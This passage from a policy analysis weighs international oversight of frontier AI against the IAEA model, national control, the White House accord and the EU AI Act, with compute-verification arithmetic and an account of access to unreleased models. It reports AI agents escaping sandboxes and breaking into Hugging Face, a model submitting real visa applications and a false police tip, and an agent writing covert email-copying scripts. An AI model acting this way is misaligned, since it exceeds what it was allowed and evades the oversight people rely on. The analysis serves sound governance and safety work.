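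This institution would be able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". None of these powers matches those of the IAEA. "Enable verification" might mean sending inspectors, but it might also mean writing a manual for national offices. If a new model could shut down a country's power grid, the institution could call governments to a meeting about it but could not order the developer to stop.

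The leaders also did not say who would settle a dispute over the first demand. For example, a developer might let evaluators question its finished model but refuse them a version without safeguards, and the two sides might disagree about whether this was sufficient.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. None of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) signed at the launch. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did welcome the Call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He also invited experts from safety institutes to work with the UN's new scientific panel on AI, one of the existing mechanisms on which states could build.

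### The scientists' letter

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026) addresses a narrower concern. Several developers had disclosed that models under test had escaped from poorly isolated environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The letter calls for stronger containment, meaning technical barriers and procedures that limit what a model can reach. It had 350 signatories according to early reports, and soon more than 400.

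Models capable of cyber attacks would at first stay disconnected from the internet by default. The international body would write standards for less drastic containment methods that let a model go online. Organisations would have to report containment failures to the body, and the reports would eventually become public.

The word "regulator" in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* is stronger than the scientists' own wording. They did not ask for inspectors or penalties, and they did not say who would compel companies to report. National law would probably have to do that. BetaKit also mentions a more ambitious idea from Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, for a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and receive incident reports.

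UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* reports that Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who signed the letter, compared the proposal to independent investigations of air accidents, from which the whole industry can learn. The comparison suggests a power that the letter leaves out, which is to examine evidence directly. Air accident investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder, whereas a registry that received only the company's account would learn only what the company chose to tell it.

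Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). This is a weak reason to reject the letter's proposals, because containment standards address engineering failures. The letter also acknowledges that the incidents can be seen as lapses in ordinary security practice.

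The table compares the powers in these plans with those the IAEA has under a comprehensive agreement.

| Plan | What others must report | What the body may check | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Accounts, material and sites | A report to the Security Council |
| Treaty letter of 2023 | Not specified | Compliance with limits on computation | Not specified |
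| The leaders' Call | Serious incidents | Not specified ("enable verification") | A meeting of states |
| The scientists' letter | Containment failures | Not specified | Publication of the incident |
| Noema | Models and information about them | National rules and, later, their enforcement | Possible loss of market access |
| Hassabis's standards body | Models, up to 30 days before release | The models' dangerous capabilities | In time, exclusion from the American market |

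### What inspectors could count

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argued in 2024 that they are well suited to regulation because they can be detected and counted, governments can deny them to particular users, and very few companies make the most advanced ones. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. At about a kilowatt each, 100,000 chips need 100 megawatts, roughly a tenth of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

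Inspectors could account for chips the way IAEA inspectors account for nuclear material in a plant. If a data centre started the year with 50,000 chips, received 10,000 and scrapped 2,000, it should have 58,000. If inspectors counted 57,000, the owner would have to explain where the missing 1,000 were. Manufacturers' sales records would provide a second check.

Even a full count of the chips would not show what they were being used for. A data centre may run an existing model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Inspectors would need records of the computing work, which they could compare with electricity use and the traffic between chips. They might also ask the developer to save copies of a model during training, then rerun a short stretch of the training to check that one copy led to the next.

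Suppose states agreed that nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without notice. This limit would be a kind of significant quantity, and inspectors could work out how quickly a hidden group of chips would reach it:

time = limit / (number of chips × operations per second for each chip)

The next table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The last column shows the results if the limit later has to fall to an eighth of its original level because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computation.

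| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time with the limit cut to an eighth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 36 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 4 days |

Under the original limit, inspections every six months would catch a group of 10,000 hidden chips in time. After the improvement in methods, inspectors would have to come about once a month. Moore's point about plutonium applies here too, because a smaller significant quantity requires more frequent inspections. But the physics of plutonium stays the same, while AI researchers are always looking for ways to train models with less compute.

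Incidents can also be counted if people report them. A company may prefer to keep quiet, but its staff or the organisation whose systems a model has entered may notice. A registry that accepted reports from all three would miss fewer cases.

Model weights are much harder to track than plutonium. Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the Network's pilot test, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable disk. Copying them leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it could with plutonium. Guarding the weights of an open-weight model is pointless because anyone may already have a copy.

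Ideas are even harder for an inspector to detect. An engineer who knows a cheaper training method can take it to another company or country. People can also make an existing model more capable by giving it new tools and instructions, without any large training run. A body that counted only chips and training runs would miss both.

International plans of this kind were still at an early stage in April 2026. But *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* found that verification is one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to work on together. American and Chinese engineers could therefore test a way of auditing a data centre before their governments agreed to use it.

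### The bargain that AI lacks

In return for accepting the NPT, states without nuclear weapons gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to work towards disarmament. But these five do not have to accept full inspections. They offer facilities voluntarily, and the IAEA's conclusions cover only selected ones, as Nuclear Engineering International explains.

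An exact copy of this system would be of little use for AI. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the two countries with the most to inspect would be largely exempt from inspection, as the nuclear powers are now. Inspecting other countries, such as Kenya or Norway, would reveal little about frontier models. Access to AI is also not an obvious reward for those countries, since companies already sell it in most of the world and anyone can download open-weight models.

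Supporters can cite the IAEA's early years as a model for how to start. It concluded its first safeguards agreement, with Canada, in 1959, long before the NPT. Most agreements in the 1960s covered only specific materials and facilities that one country had supplied to another under a cooperation agreement. A state that exports advanced chips could similarly require buyers to admit inspectors. Buyers would get chips in return, but the inspections would not cover chips that stay in the exporting country. This history also counts against supporters' preference for agreeing on red lines before setting up inspections, because nuclear inspections came first.

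Rivals can inspect each other too. Brazil and Argentina agreed on mutual nuclear inspections in 1991, and their joint agency now contributes to the IAEA's work. The United States and China could start by inspecting a few of each other's data centres. This would be harder for them because both have frontier AI companies they want to protect, whereas Brazil and Argentina had no nuclear weapons to give up.

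The EU has a precedent in Euratom, the European nuclear community. Euratom had its own safeguards before the NPT required any, and its checks now contribute to the IAEA's. A European AI inspectorate could likewise begin alone and later supply its findings to a global one. It could build on the AI Office, which already has legal powers to evaluate models. But most frontier models come from data centres outside the EU, which European inspectors could enter only with the host country's permission.

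### Private companies and moving thresholds

The IAEA deals with states, but companies own many nuclear power plants and admit its inspectors because their governments have accepted the duty to allow inspections. Company ownership of frontier models is therefore a weaker objection to a similar AI body than critics often suggest. NNSA notes that the safeguards agreements also require the IAEA to protect confidential information and avoid hampering nuclear development.

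Trade secrets are a more serious problem. An inspector with a copy of a model's weights would have the entire product, which is more than a nuclear inspector gets by learning the layout of a reactor. Inspectors could reduce this risk by working on the developer's computers and taking away only their results. The developer would then have to show that it had given them the right model. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights, would let inspectors check later that the developer was still using the model they had inspected.

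The need to keep changing the threshold is harder to deal with. The IAEA's figures for uranium have stayed the same since its first glossary in 1980, and Moore describes any change to a significant quantity as politically charged. An AI body might have to revise its threshold every year, and each reduction would give the companies newly brought under inspection a reason to oppose it. States could let a technical committee set the threshold under rules agreed in advance. They could also use the threshold only to decide which models to evaluate, and base any restrictions on the results.

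Evaluating an AI model gives a less certain result than weighing plutonium. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers chose a bad prompt or because it has detected the test. If a government had to shut down a profitable model because of a score, the developer would challenge every setting used in the test. Rules on incident reporting and disconnection from the internet are therefore better starting points than a ban on dangerous capabilities, since inspectors could establish the facts more easily.

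### What the institutes could supply

The national institutes would be most useful when inspectors had to examine a model. They know how to write tasks, bring out hidden abilities and check grades assigned by judge models. The American and Singaporean teams resolved the difference in their mathematics scores by exchanging code and logs. An inspectorate would need the same procedure for disputes, preferably with a second institute repeating any test that could lead to restrictions. The American centre's new guidance on incidents during training and evaluation could also help with the containment standards that the scientists want.

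Trained staff would be harder to provide. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, while about 850 people worked in the IAEA's safeguards department in 2015. An AI inspectorate might visit far fewer sites, but it would need engineers who could audit a data centre's chips, power supply and records. The institutes' published work is mostly about models, so they would have to hire or train most of these engineers. The institutes could start with practice inspections of government-owned supercomputers.

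Most institutes have no right of entry. The British and American institutes test what a developer agrees to show them, and they would have difficulty finding a model that a company used internally and never mentioned. IAEA inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem even though they were working under a treaty. For an international AI body, each state would have to write the inspectors' rights into its own law, and neither the United States nor China was among the first to sign even a request to explore the idea.

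## The case against a new body

Opponents of a new safety body make different arguments and have no common programme. The Trump administration wants the United States to control its own frontier models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, thinks Europe already has the law it needs, but she is relying on the kind of binding regulation that Washington rejects. Yann LeCun believes that people have misread the AI incidents of 2026. Virkkunen and LeCun were talking about risks more than institutions, but if either is right, a new institution would have much less to do.

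### National control

When Andy Burnham proposed a single set of global principles in September 2026, President Trump dismissed any worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported. A serious argument for his position is that a government that can sue a company, search its offices and cancel its federal contracts has more power over it than an international official is ever likely to have, and most of the companies concerned are American. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian commentary, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers one.

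The administration also fears losing its lead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force, the White House AI task force that Trump set up in October. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He thinks the United States can deal better with dangers from its adversaries if it is ahead of them. On this view, an international body that slowed American developers would increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

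Clayton sees little need for new law either. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports his view that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, together with the Justice Department and other agencies, can deal with harm from AI. He compared AI to aviation, where the country had promoted the industry and safety at the same time.

The comparison with aviation supports the case for a new body more than the case against one. Aviation has had an international body, the International Civil Aviation Organization, since the 1940s, and the United States helped found it. Its members agree on safety standards and national authorities apply them, so American officials still certify Boeing's aircraft.

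The administration treats the models as national assets. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Business Standard reported. It also asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute, but later dropped the request.

### What the White House accord asks of companies

Trump prefers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. The companies agreed on dates for these layers when they met the task force on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI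 accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | What it involves | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevents them from entering other systems in unintended ways | Process announced by 31 December 2026, minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff check that the controls work and have faults corrected | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
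| External auditor | An outside evaluator checks the controls too | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Independent directors receive both sets of findings and make sure the company acts on them | To meet by 31 January 2027, if possible |

Suppose a model under test gets into a hospital's computers. The internal team would find out why the controls neither stopped it nor raised an alarm, the auditor would check the repair, and the directors would make sure the company finished it. Nobody in this chain has to tell the government or the hospital. Delo points out that the accord does not require companies to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting.

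Companies also choose their own auditors, and the accord prescribes no common testing method. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they agree on them, six auditors could each use a different method, and the Network's first joint test showed that scores for a single model can differ widely. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

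### What the task force has required since

In the task force's first case, Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

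On 9 October, the task force's leaders told all AI companies that it was "not optional" to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and work with the owners of the affected systems to prevent a repetition. But Curi and colleagues noted that the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. About a week later, the task force was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). No federal law requires such reports, and bills to introduce them have stalled in Congress, Delo adds. For now, companies comply because they want to stay on good terms with the White House. That motive is strong, but it may not outlast a change of president.

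The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under-secretary, in charge of designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members did not discuss new laws or rules. The next day, NIST and two security agencies published practices, again voluntary, for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

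It may also be offering companies less regulatory liability in return for their reports. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software vendor and so a weak source, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit this liability for companies that report critical incidents. This could bring in more reports, but it would be hard to reconcile with Clayton's own rule: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

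The visa case shows the limits of a reporting duty. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the State Department about two weeks later, roughly five months after the first application. A requirement to report immediately could have eliminated the two-week delay, but someone would have had to examine the company's logs to find the applications sooner.

### Harm across borders

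American models also affect other countries. In September 2026 Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. After Washington's request to developers, the British government said that "these risks do not stop at national borders."

The American arrangements give no role to an Australian agency. The task force told Anthropic to be open with everyone affected, which could include foreigners, but it spoke of remedies for "any harmed Americans". A foreign government has to hope that the company or the US government will warn it.

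This argument supports a duty to notify other countries of AI incidents, which is more modest than an inspectorate. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed in a convention to report nuclear accidents, either directly or through the IAEA, to countries that might be affected. A similar duty for AI incidents would leave American officials in full control of American companies. The United States has already accepted a channel for incident reports with China, so it would find it hard to object in principle to one with Australia.

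The argument for national control would also be more convincing if the United States had a strong tester. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, which American officials crash into walls themselves before publishing the data and setting safety standards. The American AI centre is small, even if Delo is right that its budget is $15 million a year, and it no longer publishes its model evaluations. The administration could answer this objection without foreign help by giving the centre more money and letting it publish.

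None of this proves that an international body would do better without Washington's cooperation.

### Does the AI Act suffice?

Virkkunen told Reuters in October 2026 that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report. The Act is binding, unlike the White House accord, and it applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. The Commission has used it to send safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. It also sent them guidance on how outside evaluators should test their models.

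A new European regulator would therefore repeat work that the AI Office already does. A global one would probably have weaker powers than the AI Office, because its founders would have to limit them to what Washington and Beijing would accept. Meanwhile, the EU can influence the rest of the world through its market. Virkkunen said in an interview that international companies take European rules into account, so Europe helps to set the standards for AI (Cakirtekin, 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). She also expects countries that now refuse to regulate AI to change their minds quickly.

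This is a good argument against a second regulator. It is much less persuasive against a shared testing centre, because a law can require a company to have its model tested but cannot supply the testers. Virkkunen herself says that models are becoming harder to evaluate and the work takes talent, expertise and plenty of time. The officials who enforce the Act would also have to judge whether an outside evaluation was any good.

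The Act is also less useful when the danger arises before a model is sold. Anthropic's model filed its visa applications during testing. European officials may learn of such an accident only afterwards, and a law designed around the European market is poorly suited to preventing one in an American data centre.

Countries outside the EU, such as Kenya and Sierra Leone, have a simpler objection. They cannot enforce the AI Act, and a developer that changes its product for Europe does not have to offer the same version elsewhere. Virkkunen also seems to doubt that Europe can manage alone. In August she called loss of human control one of the most serious security risks and stressed the need for international cooperation. Her claim about the Act is compatible with a stronger Network.

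### Leaky sandboxes

In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun told Fortune rogue agents came from leaky sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated environment for testing software. In the best-known leak, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If LeCun is right, companies can solve the problem with ordinary security work, no treaty is needed, and an institution founded to stop machines from escaping human control would address the wrong danger.

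The facts mostly support him on the cause. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server. He blames the panic on people's readiness to believe AI companies' claims about how powerful their products are. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

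But if the failure lay with the company, the case for outside checks is stronger. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, shares LeCun's dislike of talk about what a model "wants". In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she treats deceptive behaviour in a test as evidence about the developer's precautions. She concludes that developers need duties to test systems before release and report incidents, liability for foreseeable harm, and enforceable conditions for releasing autonomous systems. OpenAI's employees had reported the problem, but OpenAI still put the release date first. The accord's internal teams could face the same pressure, which is a good reason to doubt voluntary promises. The 400 scientists who asked for an international body in October also thought such promises were not enough.

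Other researchers think LeCun is wrong about the danger itself. Yoshua Bengio says agents are willing to cheat and deceive in pursuit of unintended goals, and that controlled tests had shown this for months. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, cites "significant loss of control events" and says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The UN's scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition, a leaky sandbox is one way to lose control, so LeCun's explanation and the panel's warning can both be true.

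An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is harder for LeCun to explain. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that training its models to resist hidden instructions had caused this, but was not sure. A better sandbox could have kept the email from leaving, but it would not have helped anyone understand why the agent wrote the scripts. LeCun's account covers what a model can reach much better than what it tries to do, and containment alone may become less reliable as agents become more capable.

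### Duplication, recruitment and leaks

Even people who take the danger seriously may doubt that a new organisation is the right response. Developers already deal with the AI Office and the British and American institutes, and they may soon have to satisfy auditors under the accord, the common framework promised in Paris and the G20's principles. Another office could easily ask the same questions. A common body would reduce the work only if its tests replaced some of the others. Governments could avoid much of the duplication by accepting each other's results, so the opponents are probably right on this point.

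Opponents of a new international body are also right that it would be slow to hire. Its members would first have to agree on a host country, salaries and the staff's legal status, and a treaty could take years, as CERN's did. Many of its experts would then come from the national institutes, which cannot easily spare them.

But the shortage of experts is worst for small countries. Britain spends £66 million a year on its institute, or about £1 for each of its 69 million people. Models are no easier to test in a small country, so a country of five million would need an institute of the same size, at about £13 per person. Small countries could share an institute or borrow staff from a larger one, but few could build their own. Without a common tester, they would realistically have to rely on what Washington, London or the companies choose to tell them.

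Every additional office with access to an unreleased model is another place from which it could leak. The US government gave a similar reason for its request about Britain, saying that it wanted to make sure American models were secure before partners received them. Suppose each office has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in any year. With ten offices, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 per cent.

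This is a reason to limit access, but it does not clearly count against a common body. One well-guarded international site might be safer than ten national ones, although it would also attract more spies.

### When one tester is wrong

A national institute's mistake affects one country's decision, whereas a mistake by a body with binding powers would affect every country's. Suppose a tester misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. The table compares a single tester with two ways of using three testers whose mistakes are independent.

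| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed, per cent | Harmless models stopped, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One tester decides | 20 | 10 |
| Any one of three can stop a model | 0.8 | 27.1 |
| Two of three must agree to stop it | 10.4 | 2.8 |

If each tester independently misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of harmless ones, three testers who decide by majority will make fewer of both mistakes than one tester would. If any one of the three can stop a model, they will miss only 0.8% of dangerous models (0.2³ = 0.008) but stop 27% of harmless ones (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). Opponents of a new body therefore have a strong case against a single laboratory whose verdict is final. An international body could avoid this problem by having several institutes run each important test and letting developers appeal.

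The testers' mistakes would not be fully independent, because institutes that follow the same manual and use the same benchmarks will tend to overlook the same things. Common methods make results easier to compare, but a second test is most useful when it uses different methods. A common body would therefore need to let its members design some of their own tests.

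## Who controls access to unreleased models

Even an excellent test teaches an institute nothing if it cannot get the model. Once a model is on sale, testers can buy access like anyone else, but to find a danger before the public does, they need the model earlier, and only the developer can supply it. The plans for a stronger Network, a shared safety laboratory and an inspectorate all assume that somebody will provide such models. In September 2026 that assumption failed for the best-funded institute in the Network.

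### Consent, law and treaty

There are three ways to obtain an unreleased model. The developer can agree to share it, a country's law can require the developer to do so, or a treaty can give inspectors a right to see it.

Almost all testing before release depends on the developer's consent. The American institute's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered models before and after release, but they were memorandums of understanding with no legal force (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Britain relies on similar arrangements. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (May 2024), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the British institute access to their models, although they had agreed to at Bletchley Park. The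 committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and publish its reasons for refusing.

A willing company can give evaluators access to far more than a finished model. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work with its internal systems. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data and copies of a model from different stages of its training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine some unreleased models to see whether they could secretly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI linked the agreement to its promises under the White House accord.

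But an evaluator can have access that a government lacks. METR wrote a report in October on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic withheld parts from publication. Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full text. Anthropic refused because the missing passages could help other developers work faster. On 4 December he asked again, requesting a confidential copy within a week.

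A law can make testing a condition of doing business in a country. The EU's AI Act is the main example, and Australia may follow. On 10 November the Australian government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly (Piper Alderman, *Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). The rules, which a new regulator would enforce, are not yet law.

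Britain has nothing comparable. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that regulators had no power to test AI systems before release or to stop a release, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. In November, Byrne's committee listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten weaknesses. It wants a regulator, separate from the institute, that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and delay a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The safeguards would apply while a company is still developing a model.

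Such laws work best against companies that want customers in the country or have staff and computers there. Britain could keep an untested product off its market, but would find it much harder to make a Californian company hand over a model it never meant to sell in Britain.

A treaty could deal with this problem because the developer's own country would agree to admit inspectors and write that duty into its law, as states do for the IAEA. No treaty gives anyone the right to inspect AI models.

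### The home country's veto

A developer's government can also block access even when the company is willing to grant it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national" inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The department feared that attackers might exploit a jailbreak. Anthropic could not easily separate foreigners from Americans, so it cut off access for all customers.

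Four days later, a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute had received both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). As worded, the order would also have covered the institute's non-American staff. The department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, and it withdrew the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

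The legal basis for such orders is unsettled. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that export controls were designed for goods, software and technical information that cross a border. A frontier model can stay on computers in the United States while people abroad use it through the internet, so it is hard to say what has been exported. A court might decide that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. Until then, a developer would probably obey, and a foreign tester would have to wait for access.

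### September and October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, without first giving it to the British institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did have access. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

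The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Byrne in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, but that the institute still spoke to the company daily. It had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter. At that point, Anthropic's refusal could have been a decision about Mythos 5.1 alone.

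On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Mint reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said it had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That policy is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished testing that model.

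The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the restriction may have begun before the first. The institute had by then been without access to Mythos 5.1 for almost six weeks.

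Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the change the next day in a speech at Imperial College London. He said the institute was already testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He attributed this to several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, some of which took place at a gathering King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

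When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported. But he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. He announced no treaty, contract or fixed term. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

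The institute has continued to publish results since then. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed "Zero Energy", its hardest simulated attack on a company network. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The speed of progress surprised the institute. Testers who lose access for even a few months may therefore build their next test for models that are already out of date.

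The table sets out what is publicly known about the institute's access in 2026.

| Model | Month of release or report | Did the British institute have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Yes, though Anthropic did not release it to the public |
| Mythos and Fable | June | Yes, according to a minister |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September | Unclear |
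| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Yes, before its wider release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | Tested, but the timing is unclear |

Only one refusal is certain, so the voluntary system did not collapse. But Anthropic considered Mythos 5.1 too sensitive for general release. An institute that receives most models can still miss the most dangerous ones, which are the main reason to test before release.

### Was the American request reasonable?

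The White House had a sensible reason for wanting to go first. If a new model can find unknown faults in government networks, officials will want to repair them before more people get access to the model. This could justify a delay of a few weeks, but it does not explain why British testers could not work alongside American ones, as they did on Claude in 2024, under the same security rules.

The delay could also hurt the United States, because American officials who keep a model from the British institute may miss findings that their own testers have no time to produce. Brundage called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. He is probably right about capacity, since the American centre has about a ninth of the British budget.

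Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects the problem to get worse. He argues that the US government increasingly treats its country's lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". The Next Web adds that, on this view, a British-led network that needs early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal counts against McBride's prediction, but one reversal under heavy lobbying is weak evidence about the next two years.

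Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access by helping British testing firms grow and by researching verification. Both would be useful and could be done without a developer's permission. But if the institute stopped testing models before release, the government would lose its best source of early warning.

### What the AI Act covers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. The Commission can proceed in steps, which Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, links to three articles of the Act:

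1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, for example if the information is insufficient.
3. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to correct faults, and if necessary to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

To evaluate a model, the AI Office can request access to it, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million.

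These powers probably do not include a right to test models before release, because Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a developer places a model on the market. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* points out that this exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states, however, that the Commission could evaluate models before release.

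Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the EU AI Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. A company that sells one of the most powerful models in Europe must have evaluated it, reduced its risks and protected it against theft, so the Act influences what happens during development. But the AI Office can generally examine that work only once the model is on the European market.

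Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists think the Act does not apply to internal tests such as the one that led to the summer's Hugging Face break-in, while a Commission official told Euronews that it could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Even if the official is right, the AI Office would get access only after the harm had occurred, too late for tests meant to prevent it.

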